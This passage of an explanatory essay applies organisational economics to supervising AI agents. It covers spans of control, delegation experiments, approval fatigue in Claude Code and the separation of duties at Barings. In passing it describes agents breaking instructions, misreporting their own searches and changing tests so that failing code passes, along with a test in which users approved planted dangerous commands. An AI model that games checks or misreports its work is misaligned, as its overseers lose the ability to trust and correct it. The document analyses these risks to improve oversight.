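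In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) use a model with a user, a provider and a platform to analyse who should decide whether an account holder may let an AI agent do what the holder could do by hand. A platform with an unconditional veto discourages users and providers from investing. If users have an unconditional right to use AI agents, that investment is safer, but other people may suffer. For example, an AI agent that summarises a group chat also reads messages from people who never agreed to it. Zhang and Xu see the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity as a conflict over commercial value, and the dispute between WeChat and Doubao as one in which privacy weighs more heavily.

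Zhang and Xu propose certification as a compromise. The platform would have to admit an AI agent that met certain conditions, such as the user's explicit and revocable permission, records that others can audit, and limits on how often it contacts the site. Their simulations support this arrangement, but they chose the values for illustration and did not estimate them from a real dispute. Certification also requires that someone can check whether agents meet the conditions.

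A user can avoid the risk of hold-up, in this case being blocked, by using the platform's own AI agent. Shahidi and colleagues call this a "bowling-shoe" agent, because the platform supplies it as a bowling alley supplies shoes, and they call an agent that the user brings to several sites "bring-your-own". The platform's agent has better access to the site's data and functions, but its conflict of interest may lead it to steer the user towards products that are more profitable for the platform.

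### Sorting five tasks

Transaction cost economics suggests who should do a piece of work when both sides are people or companies. For AI agents, the same concerns raise the questions of whether the user can undo the result, whether it is easy to check, how much the agent needs to know about the particular company, and how bad a failure would be. The need for company knowledge is similar to specific investment, because whatever the user invests in explaining the business may be lost if the provider or the model changes.

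Here are five sample tasks at a mid-sized manufacturer:

| Task | Can the user undo it? | Ease of checking | Company knowledge needed | Cost of failure | What to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a customer list to a new format | Yes, from the original file | Easy | Little | Low | All of it |
| Fix a fault in an internal reporting tool | Yes, before others rely on the reports | Fairly easy with good tests | Some | Moderate | The repair; a programmer reviews it before release |
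| Answer an important customer's complaint | Only until someone sends the reply | Easy for the person who knows the customer | Much | Moderate to high | The draft |
| Pay $80,000 to a new supplier | Often not | Easy beforehand, with the right documents | Some | High | Preparing the payment, but not approving it |
| Choose the supplier that will design a key component | Only at great cost | Hard for years | Much | Very high | Gathering information |

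The customer list and the reporting tool are reasonably safe to hand over. The payment is riskier even though it is easy to check, because the check is useful only before the money is sent. The choice of supplier is a poor candidate for delegation on every question. A wrong choice may not become apparent until the first component arrives, as Boeing found with the rear fuselage.

Spinellis would delegate tasks that are bounded, observable, reversible and supported by objective checks, if a competent person can review the result. The customer list and the reporting tool meet these criteria. The reply to the customer has no objective test, but he lists drafting as suitable. He would have people keep final responsibility for irreversible financial transactions, which matches the treatment of the payment. He also warns against delegating the kind of thinking that people are trying to develop,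 which none of the four questions in the table covers. If the company is training a junior programmer, it may be better for that person to fix the fault in the reporting tool by hand.

Tomašev and colleagues use criteria that also change how some tasks are sorted. They consider both the amount and the sensitivity of the information a task requires. Converting the customer list needs little explanation, but the list may contain personal data, so the company should give it only to a provider it trusts with such data. They also consider how subjective success is. A reply to an angry customer has no single correct version, so the user should expect to revise it several times. They add that thorough monitoring may make an AI agent more expensive than a person for tasks with serious consequences. This could apply to the payment if the company makes only a few each month and an employee could prepare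 one in ten minutes.

The table divides four of the five tasks between the AI agent and a person, and this division creates a new risk. Suppose the AI agent takes the new supplier's bank details from a fraudulent email and enters them correctly in the payment form. A manager who sees only the form has no reason to reject the payment. To catch the fraud, the manager needs to see where the details came from and confirm them with the supplier through a contact the company already had.

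## Factories in south-east Essex: how many subordinates one manager can direct

In the mid-1950s, the British sociologist Joan Woodward and her team visited about 100 manufacturers in south-east Essex, roughly half of those in the area. They spent between half a day and a week at each one, recording how the company organised its managers, how it made its products and how well it was doing. The team's research unit, based at a local technical college, opened in 1953 with funding partly from the Marshall Plan, according to the *Introduction* (2010) to a book of essays in Woodward's honour.

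Among other things, the team recorded spans of control. A manager's span of control is the number of subordinates who report directly to them. Writers on management had long looked for the best number, and Lyndall Urwick, one of the most influential, still insisted in 1956 that nobody could directly supervise more than five or six people whose work interlocks. Few supervisors in Essex had so small a team. Mintzberg, in *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979), gives these averages from Woodward's results:

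| | Unit production | Mass production | Process production |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company makes | Prototypes, large equipment and small orders to a customer's requirements | Large batches of standard goods, often on assembly lines | Liquids, gases and chemicals, often in a continuous flow |
| Subordinates per first-line supervisor | 23 | 48 | 13 |
| Subordinates per chief executive | 4 | 7 | 10 |
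| Other employees per manager | 23 | 16 | 8 |

First-line supervisors in mass production, who were directly in charge of the workers, had eight times as many subordinates as Urwick's upper limit allowed, and a few had more than 90. His limit did fit the top of these companies, where managers often had five to seven subordinates.

Woodward also compared companies' spans with their commercial success. The successful companies tended to have spans close to the average for their type of production. A span that suited a shipbuilder would therefore have been wrong for an assembly line, which undermined the search for one ideal number.

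How each kind of company coordinated its work helps explain the differences. In mass production, planning staff had already broken the job into simple, fixed steps, so supervisors had few instructions left to give. In unit production, every order was different, and skilled workers sorted out problems among themselves or with a supervisor who knew the craft, which is easier in a small group. In the process plants, machines did most of the production, and the remaining employees were largely skilled people who maintained the equipment in small teams. Their supervisors had few subordinates but did not watch them especially closely. Mintzberg prefers the term "unit size" to "span of control" because having few subordinates need not mean controlling them tightly.

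### The Aston researchers' reply

Hickson, Pugh and Pheysey (1969), at the University of Aston in Birmingham, tested Woodward's claim that production technology shapes a whole organisation. In *Operations technology and organization structure*, they reported little support for it in a varied sample of organisations in the English Midlands. Size explained more than technology did, with larger organisations relying more on written rules and standard procedures, whatever they produced. The Aston group thought technology affected only the jobs close to production, and that Woodward saw its influence throughout her companies because most of them were small.

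The Aston reply did not contradict Woodward's finding about the spans of first-line supervisors, because they work close to production. Collins and Hull (1986) describe the pattern as widely replicated. Their study of 95 manufacturers in New Jersey, *Technology and Span of Control*, tested whether it arises because tasks vary more in some kinds of production than in others. A review that Mintzberg cites found that size better predicted how far an organisation relied on formal rules and how centralised it was, while technology better predicted spans and the number of management levels.

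### Counting relationships

The best-known argument for a small span was arithmetical. In 1933 V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, counted the relationships a manager might have to keep in mind. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he has a direct relationship with each. Dick's view of Harry and Harry's view of Dick add two cross relationships. Graicunas also thought Tom deals differently with Dick when Harry is in the room, and with Harry when Dick is, which adds two group relationships and brings the total to six.

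With n subordinates there are n direct relationships and n(n − 1) cross relationships. Each subordinate can also appear together with any combination of the others, which gives n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) group relationships. The total is

n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1).

This gives 44 relationships for four subordinates, 100 for five and 222 for six. A fifth subordinate more than doubles the total, so Graicunas warned executives to think hard before adding one.

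For the average mass-production supervisor in Essex, with 48 subordinates, the formula gives nearly seven quadrillion relationships. The supervisors could cope because almost none of these relationships ever needed their attention. Two workers at distant points on an assembly line, for example, may never need to talk, and if they do, they may not need the supervisor. Graicunas counted every possible relationship equally, whether it came up every hour or never. He even counted a group of three subordinates three times, once for each person the manager might be addressing.

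Urwick's limit applies only to subordinates whose work interlocks. Bank of America once had more than 600 California branches reporting directly to headquarters, but each branch served its own customers and seldom depended on another. Similarly, a user with twenty AI agents that each translate a separate document has only the direct relationship with each agent to manage, whereas agents editing the same program can also interfere with one another in many combinations.

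### What wider spans save and what they cost

The span of control affects how many managers an organisation has to pay. *Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) gives the example of an organisation with 600 front-line workers. If each manager supervises five people instead of four, the organisation needs 150 managers in four layers instead of 202 in five.

In *The Flattening Firm*, Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf (2006) studied more than 300 large US companies and found that the average number of managers reporting to the chief executive rose from about four in 1986 to about seven in the late 1990s. The number of levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by about a quarter. In Gallup's surveys, the average US manager's team grew from 11 people in 2024 to roughly 12 in 2025. That average covers all industries, so it hides the differences that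 Woodward found, and a few very large teams can raise it a great deal.

*Span of Control and Span of Attention* (Bandiera, Prat, Sadun and Wulf, 2014) compared the number of direct reports chief executives had at 65 companies with records of how they spent their time. Those with more direct reports spent more time inside the company, especially in planned meetings with many participants from different departments, so a wider span does not seem to give executives more time for other things. In such a meeting, a manager can settle matters with ten people at once, where Graicunas would have counted thousands of separate relationships. But the study compared different companies, so it does not establish that widening a particular executive's span would change how they work.

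Fewer layers can also mean fewer checks. In a laboratory experiment that Mintzberg describes, Carzo and Yanouzas gave the same ordering decisions to two organisations of 15 people. One had four levels, with two subordinates for each manager, and the other had a president who directly supervised the other 14. Both took about the same time to make decisions, because the flat organisation spent less time passing them upwards but more time settling disagreements. The four-level organisation made more profit, which Carzo and Yanouzas attributed to repeated review of its decisions.

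Spans also vary widely among organisations that do the same work. The 678 Texas school districts that Meier and Bohte studied averaged 13.8 teachers per school administrator, but the figure ranged from 3 to more than 30. Meier and Bohte built their study on a 1937 proposal by Luther Gulick, an American scholar of public administration, that a manager can supervise more people if they do similar work, if staff and conditions are stable, and if everyone is in one building. Spans were related to all three conditions, though not in the same way at each level of the hierarchy. They were also related to how well the districts performed, but not in the pattern Woodward found.

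### Passing up only the exceptions

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) offers a theory of why spans differ. Workers learn to solve the common problems themselves and pass the rest to a manager who specialises in harder ones. Managers can pass the hardest problems further up. With this arrangement, called management by exception, the organisation doesn't have to teach every worker everything, but each problem passed up takes some of a manager's time.

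Suppose each subordinate meets one problem per period and passes up a share q. Each problem that reaches the manager takes up a fraction h of the period. With n subordinates, the manager is busy for n × q × h of the period. This can't exceed the whole period, so the largest possible span is

n = 1/(hq).

If h = 0.2 and q = 0.25, one manager can direct 20 people. If subordinates do not flag their failures, the manager has to read everything, so q = 1 and the span falls to 5. These numbers are illustrative. The formula gives an upper limit, because a manager with no spare time would build up a backlog whenever several problems arrived at once.

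The formula suggests two ways to widen a span. Better training or instructions lower q, because subordinates can solve more problems alone. Better communication lowers h, because each question takes less time to explain and answer. According to Garicano's theory, subordinates learn more and decide more themselves when knowledge is easier to acquire, but need to know less and rely more on the manager when asking is easier.

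A person supervising AI agents faces the same limit, but agents work faster. Suppose the period is a working day and each agent meets ten problems a day instead of one. With h and q unchanged, the person can supervise only two agents instead of twenty workers, and resolves five problems a day in either case. A company planning its staffing should therefore count the problems that will reach each supervisor, because the number of agents is a poor guide to the workload.

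The theory also assumes that subordinates know when they are stuck. Suppose an AI agent again gets one problem a day, cannot solve 25% of its problems, and recognises only four fifths of those. It flags 20% of its problems and gives wrong answers to another 5% without flagging them. A supervisor who looks only at flagged problems appears to have time for 25 agents instead of 20, because the agents overlook some of their failures, but more than one wrong answer a day gets through. If the supervisor also reads a quarter of the unflagged work, and each item takes as long as a flagged one, the span falls to 12 agents, and three quarters of the unflagged failures still get through.

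Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to find out how many AI agents an expert can oversee with an acceptably low error rate. They expect the answer to depend on the task, since critical work justifies closer and more expensive oversight than routine work. They also borrow from contingency theory, which grew out of studies like Woodward's and holds that no one structure is always best. An organisation can fix its checkpoints in advance if conditions are stable. Under uncertainty, they would have people step in when an agent escalates a problem, which works only as well as the agent can recognise the problem.

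### Coordinating without a supervisor

Garicano's manager answers questions, but organisations have other ways to keep work coordinated. Mintzberg lists five, each of which has a rough equivalent for AI agents:

| How the work is coordinated | Mintzberg's example | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual adjustment: the people doing the work talk to each other | Two people paddling a canoe | Agents send each other messages or read shared files |
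| Direct supervision: one person gives instructions and monitors others | A quarterback calling the plays | A person or a lead agent assigns and reviews the work |
| Standardization of work processes | A purchasing agent who must get three bids on orders over $10,000 | Written procedures, and permissions that block other courses of action |
| Standardization of outputs | A taxi driver who knows the destination and chooses the route | Automatic tests and required formats |
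| Standardization of skills | A surgeon and an anaesthetist who know what to expect of each other | The provider's training of the model |

Standardisation coordinates work through fixed procedures, output requirements or trained skills instead of a supervisor's orders. Mintzberg argues that as work gets more complicated, organisations tend to move from mutual adjustment to direct supervision and then to standardisation, but return to mutual adjustment for the most complex work. Nobody could write the procedures for the first moon landing in advance, so thousands of specialists had to keep adapting to one another.

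The more an organisation standardises, the larger its units can be, because the supervisor has less to do. This applies to skills as well as procedures. When Mintzberg wrote the book, he and fifty colleagues at his university reported to one dean, with no department heads. Mutual adjustment, in which people coordinate by constantly talking to one another, requires small units, so a research team may have a narrow span even though its manager gives few orders.

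A large unit does not necessarily give its members more freedom. Mintzberg once spoke to eighty branch managers of Canadian banks, whose main complaint was that head office's rules kept them from acting as real managers. Procedures and permissions may likewise leave an AI agent little to decide, even when it works for hours without supervision.

The three kinds of rules for AI agents fail in different ways. A written procedure suits work whose correct steps are known in advance, but the agent may not follow it. In many of the user reports in *Babysitting AI Agents*, an agent had broken an explicit instruction. A permission does not depend on the agent's compliance. An agent whose account has no access to the payment system cannot pay anyone through it, however badly it has misread its instructions. Mintzberg quotes a precedent from the sociologist Charles Perrow, in which the typewriter made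 office rules about the size and clarity of handwriting unnecessary.

A test is useful where the right result is easier to describe than the right steps. Like the acceptance tests in software outsourcing, it can also reveal some of the hidden failures in the example above, so the supervisor has less to read. The case of the Fremont car plant covers the separate problem of preventing faults.

An organisation that replaces supervisors of AI agents with procedures, tests and permissions still needs someone who can stop the agents and has the time and knowledge to deal with problems the rules don't cover. Mintzberg cites an account of the 1965 power failure across much of the north-eastern United States and part of Canada, which blames the lack of an effective override on the automatic electricity grid.

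### Controlling behaviour, results or shared norms

William Ouchi, an American management scholar, asked what an organisation has to know before it can control work in each way. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), he named two conditions. One is how well the organisation understands which actions lead to a good result. The other is how well it can measure the result. Together they give four situations, shown here with Ouchi's examples and a possible task for an AI agent:

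| | The result is easy to measure | The result is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **The right steps are known** | Control behaviour or results (the Apollo moon programme). *AI agent: moving records to a new database* | Control behaviour (a tin can factory). *AI agent: checking whether a new supplier is under sanctions* |
| **The right steps are not known** | Control results (a fashion boutique). *AI agent: making a slow program run faster* | Rely on shared norms (a research laboratory). *AI agent: deciding which research project to fund* |

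The owner of a boutique may not be able to explain what makes a good salesperson but can count the sales. Likewise, a user can let an AI agent find its own way to speed up a program, then measure the running time and check that the program still gives the same answers. (A user who measured only the running time would invite the kind of distortion that Kerr described.)

In the sanctions check, by contrast, a report of "no matches found" looks the same whether the AI agent searched every relevant list or none. The user therefore has to control the agent's behaviour, by telling it which lists to search and keeping a log of the searches. The log should come from the software that runs the searches, since the agent's own account may be wrong.

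Where neither condition holds, Ouchi thought organisations must rely on what he called clan control. They select people carefully, spend years teaching them the organisation's values, and then trust them to act on those values. A research laboratory, for example, cannot prescribe the steps to a discovery and may not know for a decade whether a project was worthwhile, so much of its control comes from choosing researchers who care about good work.

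This form of control carries over least well to AI agents. An agent has dispositions from its training, and copies of a model have more similar dispositions than any group of colleagues. But the provider chose that training for all its customers. If Anthropic's explanation of the office shop's discounts is right, such dispositions can work against the principal. A company can write its values into the agent's instructions, but it cannot watch the agent act on them for ten years before trusting it with an important decision. The company would do better to let the agent gather information about the possible research projects and leave the choice to people.

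### Groups of AI agents with and without a supervisor

Some systems use one AI agent to direct others, so the question of span is partly technical. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, describe the research feature that Anthropic built for Claude. A lead agent breaks a question into parts, gives them to other agents that search at the same time, and decides whether their answers are good enough or another round is needed. The lead runs on a more capable and expensive model than the searchers. Much like a manual for new managers, Anthropic's advice is to give each searcher a clear objective, a description of the expected output, guidance on which tools to use, and limits.

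The lead agent can become a bottleneck as the number of searchers grows. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting the searchers write their findings to shared files, so the lead does not have to read everything they produce. In Garicano's terms, this lowers both the share of the work that reaches the manager and the time each piece takes. The drawback is that the lead may never see an error in a file. In *Lost in Delegation*, agents that received only another agent's final answer did worse when a source was missing.

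Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of groups across 180 combinations of model, task and structure. Some groups had a central coordinator, some let the agents talk to one another, and some had agents that worked without contact. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, groups with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

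Agents without contact multiplied errors by 17.2 compared with a single agent, while groups with a coordinator multiplied them by 4.4. The coordinator thus caught many mistakes, but the group still made more than a single agent did. In web browsing, where agents had to react to what they found, groups whose members talked to one another did slightly better than groups with a coordinator.

These results are close to what one would expect from Woodward and Mintzberg. Supervision helps when the parts of a job are separate, but dividing a job does more harm than good when its parts depend heavily on one another. In 2025, Anthropic similarly advised against using groups of agents for work in which they all need the same context or depend on each other in many ways. The experiments used models from 2025, so better models may relax this limit.

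AI agents seem to be particularly weak at mutual adjustment. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu and colleagues (2026) let groups of agents organise their own discussions. The groups did worse than their best members, by up to 37.6%, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The agents tended to compromise between expert and inexpert opinions instead of deferring to the expert, and larger groups compromised more. A supervisor could have told the group whose answer to use. But as the office shop's chief executive showed, a supervising agent built on the same model may also have poor judgment.

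When jobs are separate and easy to check, an organisation can do without discussion. Schneier and Sanders describe a system from Microsoft Research in which up to five teams of AI agents race to finish the same task. Five teams typically produced a result about twice as fast as one, with no loss of effectiveness, but used about twice as much computing. The teams don't need to coordinate, and the supervisor only needs a reliable way to recognise a finished job.

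## Procurement officers in Punjab: the cost of controls and of delegating too little

Procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, buy everyday supplies such as paper and printer toner for government offices. Before the government pays for a purchase, an auditor from the Accountant General's office has to approve the paperwork. This check is supposed to stop officers from overpaying or taking bribes. But an auditor can also delay payment for an honest purchase, and a supplier who expects to wait months for payment has reason to charge more.

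In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) tested what happens when the officers get more autonomy. With the provincial government, they randomly assigned 600 procurement officers in 26 districts to four groups. One group got more autonomy, one could earn a bonus, one got both, and one got neither. Officers with more autonomy each had a cash fund of 100,000 rupees, then about $1,000, that they could spend without the auditor's prior approval. For their other purchases, the auditor could demand only the documents on a fixed list. The bonus was worth up to two months' salary and depended on how good an officer's prices were compared with other officers' prices.

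Autonomy alone lowered prices by 9% without lowering the quality of the goods. The bonus had little effect on average.

Both results depended on the auditor. Some auditors left many approvals until the end of the fiscal year, and autonomy lowered prices most for the officers under those auditors. The bonus worked only where the auditor did not cause delays. An officer held up mainly by the auditor can do little to earn a bonus.

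The officers bought standard goods, whose prices are easy to compare, so the experiment does not show that a government could safely drop prior approval for a motorway. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the study, recommends combining greater autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase. It also notes that the long-run effects may differ, because more autonomy might attract dishonest people to the officers' jobs, while reducing auditors' power might attract better applicants to auditing.

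Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, found a similar pattern in the Nigerian civil service. They combined engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects with a survey of how the responsible organisations managed their staff. Organisations that gave staff more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. In an earlier version of the paper, covering 63 organisations, the difference was 18% for one standard deviation of autonomy, roughly the gap between an average organisation and one near the top sixth. These are correlations, because nobody assigned the management practices at random. An organisation may monitor its staff closely because its projects are already failing, which would produce the same pattern.

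### Who signs and who decides

In Punjab, the auditors used their right to refuse purchases to slow things down. Often, though, a superior has the right to decide but hardly uses it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with too many decisions to make can't study them all. If the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, the superior does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because overruling it blindly could lead to something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

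Subordinates who are also given formal authority have more reason to look for good options, because they know that nobody will overrule them. But they will choose the option they prefer, which may not be the best one for the superior.

Take a manager and a procurement officer who have to choose a supplier. (The numbers are illustrative and simplify Aghion and Tirole's model.) The best supplier for the manager would save $1,000. The officer prefers another one, perhaps because it is easier to deal with, which would save $800. If the manager keeps the decision, the manager has time to find the best supplier in 30% of cases. The officer, who may be overruled, does the research needed to make a proposal in only half of cases. When the manager hasn't done the research, they approve the officer's proposal if there is one. The expected saving is

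0.3 × $1,000 + 0.7 × 0.5 × $800 = $580.

If the officer has the final say, the officer does the research in 80% of cases and the manager does none. The expected saving is then 0.8 × $800 = $640, so the manager gains by delegating. If the officer's favourite supplier would save only $500, the manager does better by keeping the decision.

With an AI agent, the comparison changes, because there is no reason to expect it to search harder when it has the final say. Suppose that it finds its preferred supplier in 80% of cases either way:

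| Expected saving per purchase | The subordinate's favourite saves $800 | The subordinate's favourite saves $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer proposes, manager decides | $580 | $475 |
| Officer decides | **$640** | $400 |
| AI agent proposes, manager decides | $748 | $580 |
| AI agent decides | $640 | $400 |

In this example, the manager always saves more by keeping the final say over an AI agent, so the only reason to let the agent decide is to save the manager's time. If the agent's favourite supplier saves $800, keeping the decision is worth $108 per purchase. The manager should therefore let the agent decide if the research costs more than $108, as it probably does for paper and toner.

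According to Aghion and Tirole, urgent decisions and a wide span of control also shift real authority to subordinates. They argue that the best organisations are, in a sense, always overloaded, because subordinates have more reason to show initiative when their superior has little time to interfere. This argument also fails for AI agents, because an overloaded user loses control without making the agent more motivated.

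*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to managers who ask an AI system for advice. If the system chooses which options to present and how to describe the trade-offs, it can gain real authority even though the manager still signs off. Some of that authority may belong to the provider. Park compared an open model before and after the training that gives it its values, and the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances changed. Better instructions could not fully undo this. The evidence comes from invented scenarios, but a manager who wants real authority over a choice of supplier should probably ask which suppliers the AI agent left out.

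### Why managers keep too much

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's theory into a laboratory game. A principal and an agent faced a set of projects that looked identical until someone found out what they were worth. Each player chose an effort level between 0 and 100, which was also their percentage chance of finding out. More effort cost more money. The player with authority chose the project, and the principal could hand this authority to the agent before either chose an effort level.

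In some versions of the game, the agent's favourite project was nearly as good for the principal as the principal's own, so a principal who wanted to earn as much as possible should have delegated. Principals delegated in only about 40% of these cases. Their expectations of how hard agents would work were reasonable, and in a clear majority of cases implied that delegating would earn them more.

Fehr and colleagues found that principals disliked having an agent overrule them. Some principals delegated, found out which project was best for them, and then watched the agent choose another. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had found out nothing, although both groups had received the same payoff. Principals also delegated more in a version where they could never learn which project was best and so could not be overruled, even though delegating was less profitable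 there. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people want to avoid the regret of knowing the right answer, seeing someone else choose the wrong one, and wishing they had kept the decision.

Losing authority also reduced effort. Between 30% and 50% of the players without authority made no effort, although a little effort cost almost nothing and was nearly always worthwhile. An AI agent is unlikely to respond this way, but a person who reviews its work might stop preparing for decisions if they feel that the agent is the one really making them.

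In a related experiment, Björn Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value the right to decide for its own sake. Participants first stated the least effort they would require from an agent before giving up control. Their answers identified two gambles, one with control and one without, that they considered equally good. Later they put a price on the same two gambles with no control attached to either. A large majority gave a higher price to the gamble they would have faced after delegating, so they had been willing to give up money to stay in control.

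Research on micromanagement suggests that supervisors also overrate what their involvement adds. In a study by Jeffrey Pfeffer and colleagues (1998), people who believed they had supervised the production of an advertisement rated it more highly than people who judged the same advertisement without that belief. A user who has revised an AI agent's instructions six times may similarly overestimate how much the sixth revision improved the result.

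Managers can also keep too much work even when they don't mind giving up control. Suppose a weekly report takes a manager two hours. Teaching someone else to write it would take six hours, after which the manager would need half an hour a week to check it. Delegating would save an hour and a half a week and make up for the training time after four weeks. But in the first week, it would take six and a half hours instead of two. A manager who is already working late will write the report again, and will be just as busy next week. In this delegation paradox, the managers who most need to free up time are the least able to spend time handing over work.

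An AI agent makes the paradox less severe when the initial explanation takes twenty minutes instead of six hours. The paradox remains because some tasks still need long instructions, tests and access to company systems. The manager in the example should also ask whether the report will stay the same for four weeks. If its format changes every month, doing it by hand may be the right choice. The earlier break-even calculation treats each job separately, so it understates the value of reusable instructions.

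### When control lowers effort

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) describes an experiment in which control made people less generous. Each agent had 120 points and chose how many to give to the principal, who received two points for each point given. The principal could leave the choice to the agent or require a minimum. When the principal could require 10 points, agents gave about 17.5 on average if the minimum was imposed and about 23 if it was not. The minimum made the most selfish agents give something, but many others gave less than they would have given freely. When the principal could require 20 points, the two averages were almost the same.

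Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) later repeated the experiment with other students and got less striking results. Control again discouraged some people, but usually not enough to make it a bad choice for the principal.

Fehr and colleagues attribute these hidden costs to reciprocity, meaning that people do less for a principal who controls them. An AI agent has no known equivalent. It has no information about whether its user trusts colleagues more, and inspecting its work today won't make it slower tomorrow. A user can therefore impose limits that would insult an experienced employee, such as a $20 spending cap. The hidden costs largely disappear, unless models trained on human writing turn out to imitate people's reactions to distrust.

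Controls still have other drawbacks. In Punjab, the auditors' delays raised prices, and an AI agent that has to wait for permission at every step loses much of its speed. The user also has to consider each request, and may not have enough attention for all of them.

### What users approve

Claude Code originally asked its users to approve actions one by one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. To test this, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. As testers got tired or used to approving, the share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session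 to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers' approval looks a lot like the rubber-stamping in Aghion and Tirole's theory, because they had formal authority over each command but seldom used it. However, they were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

Suppose, for illustration, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that a user spends ten seconds on each request. Reading 1,000 requests takes about 2.8 hours. If the user catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, reading the requests is worthwhile only if each dangerous command would do damage equivalent to more than about 20 hours of the user's time. If the user catches 5%, the threshold rises to about 56 hours. Reading the requests could therefore be worthwhile for someone protecting a customer database but not for someone working on a copy of a file.

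Users examine plans much more closely than commands, and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan is short, comes before the work starts and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. A command may concern a technical detail the user would have to look up. Asking users to approve a few plans therefore seems a better use of their attention than asking them to approve hundreds of commands.

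In August 2026, Anthropic made a different arrangement the default for many customers. A separate program, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

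Many users had already stopped approving each step, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. The classifier adds control for these users but removes some for those who had approved every action.

### Too little autonomy or the right amount

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that users give AI agents less autonomy than the agents can handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Among its own employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also notes that even the longest stretches of uninterrupted work are far shorter than METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

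This comparison is weak evidence of whether users are too cautious. METR counts the hours a person would need, not the agent's running time, and its estimate allows the agent to fail half the time in tests where a failure harms nobody. A user who won't accept a 50% failure rate in a payment system is not delegating too little. The employees' results are more relevant, but the models and the product were improving at the same time, so the better work may have led to the reduced supervision rather than the reverse.

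More supervision does not always mean less trust, either. On Anthropic's platform for developers, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving each step is less practical when there are many steps. On complex tasks in Claude Code, the AI agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, while users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. A user may reasonably grant more freedom to an AI agent that asks good questions, though Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

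The right amount of autonomy also depends on the user. In Anthropic's later study of 400,000 sessions, each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, and each from a novice to about five. Experts may have learned to trust the agent, but they also give instructions it can follow for longer and recover better when something goes wrong. Giving novices the same permissions would not give them the experts' ability to notice mistakes.

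### Barings and the separation of duties

The collapse of Barings, a 230-year-old British bank, shows what can happen when a principal delegates too much. Nick Leeson traded for the bank in Singapore and also ran the back office, which recorded and settled the trades. This let him hide unauthorised trades and their losses in an account numbered 88888. By the time the bank failed in February 1995, it had lost £827 million. Its internal auditors had warned the previous year that Leeson held too much power, but he kept both jobs.

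The official inquiry found that managers had failed to understand Leeson's work, separate his duties, establish controls and act on warnings. It was also unclear which of them was supposed to supervise him. Spinellis points out that the inquiry did not blame delegation as such.

Barings could have given Leeson considerable freedom to trade if someone else had kept the records and enforced a limit on losses. The officers in Punjab had this kind of freedom. They could spend the cash fund without prior approval, but the fund was small and they had to account for what they spent.

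An AI agent is in Leeson's position if it does the work and also controls the evidence of how it went. A coding agent that can change the tests may make a failing program appear to pass. An agent that pays invoices and also reconciles the bank account can repeat the same error in both, which can hide the error even if the agent has no motive to do so. The user should get payment records directly from the bank, keep the tests where the agent can't edit them, and let only a person raise a spending limit. A second AI agent can check the first one's work, though the office shop case gives reason to doubt a supervisor built on the same model.

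### How to tell caution from under-delegation

A person who keeps approving every step an AI agent takes may be protecting something valuable or may simply dislike letting go. Their stated reasons won't show which, since either kind of person can say that the agent makes mistakes. The effects of their decisions are more informative. If a user has reviewed 500 actions and refused five, it helps to know whether those five would have done harm and how many of the 495 approved actions were harmful.

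Users can test whether they delegate too little by running a small version of the Punjab experiment. A team could take tasks that can be undone and randomly assign some to step-by-step approval and let the rest run freely within fixed limits. Someone who doesn't know which tasks were approved step by step would then check all the results with equal care. If the errors are similar in both groups and the approved tasks take twice as long, the team has been delegating too little. If the free-running tasks contain more errors, and those errors do more harm than the time saved is worth, the team's caution was justified. The team should repeat the trial after a major change of model.

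Such a trial can't settle whether to relax controls on rare disasters. If an AI agent deletes something irreplaceable once in 1,000 tasks, a trial of 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of including no such deletion. The team would do better to block that action through the agent's permissions, which takes up no one's attention, and use the trial for everything else.

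## Dentists, taxis and repair shops: buying work the buyer cannot judge

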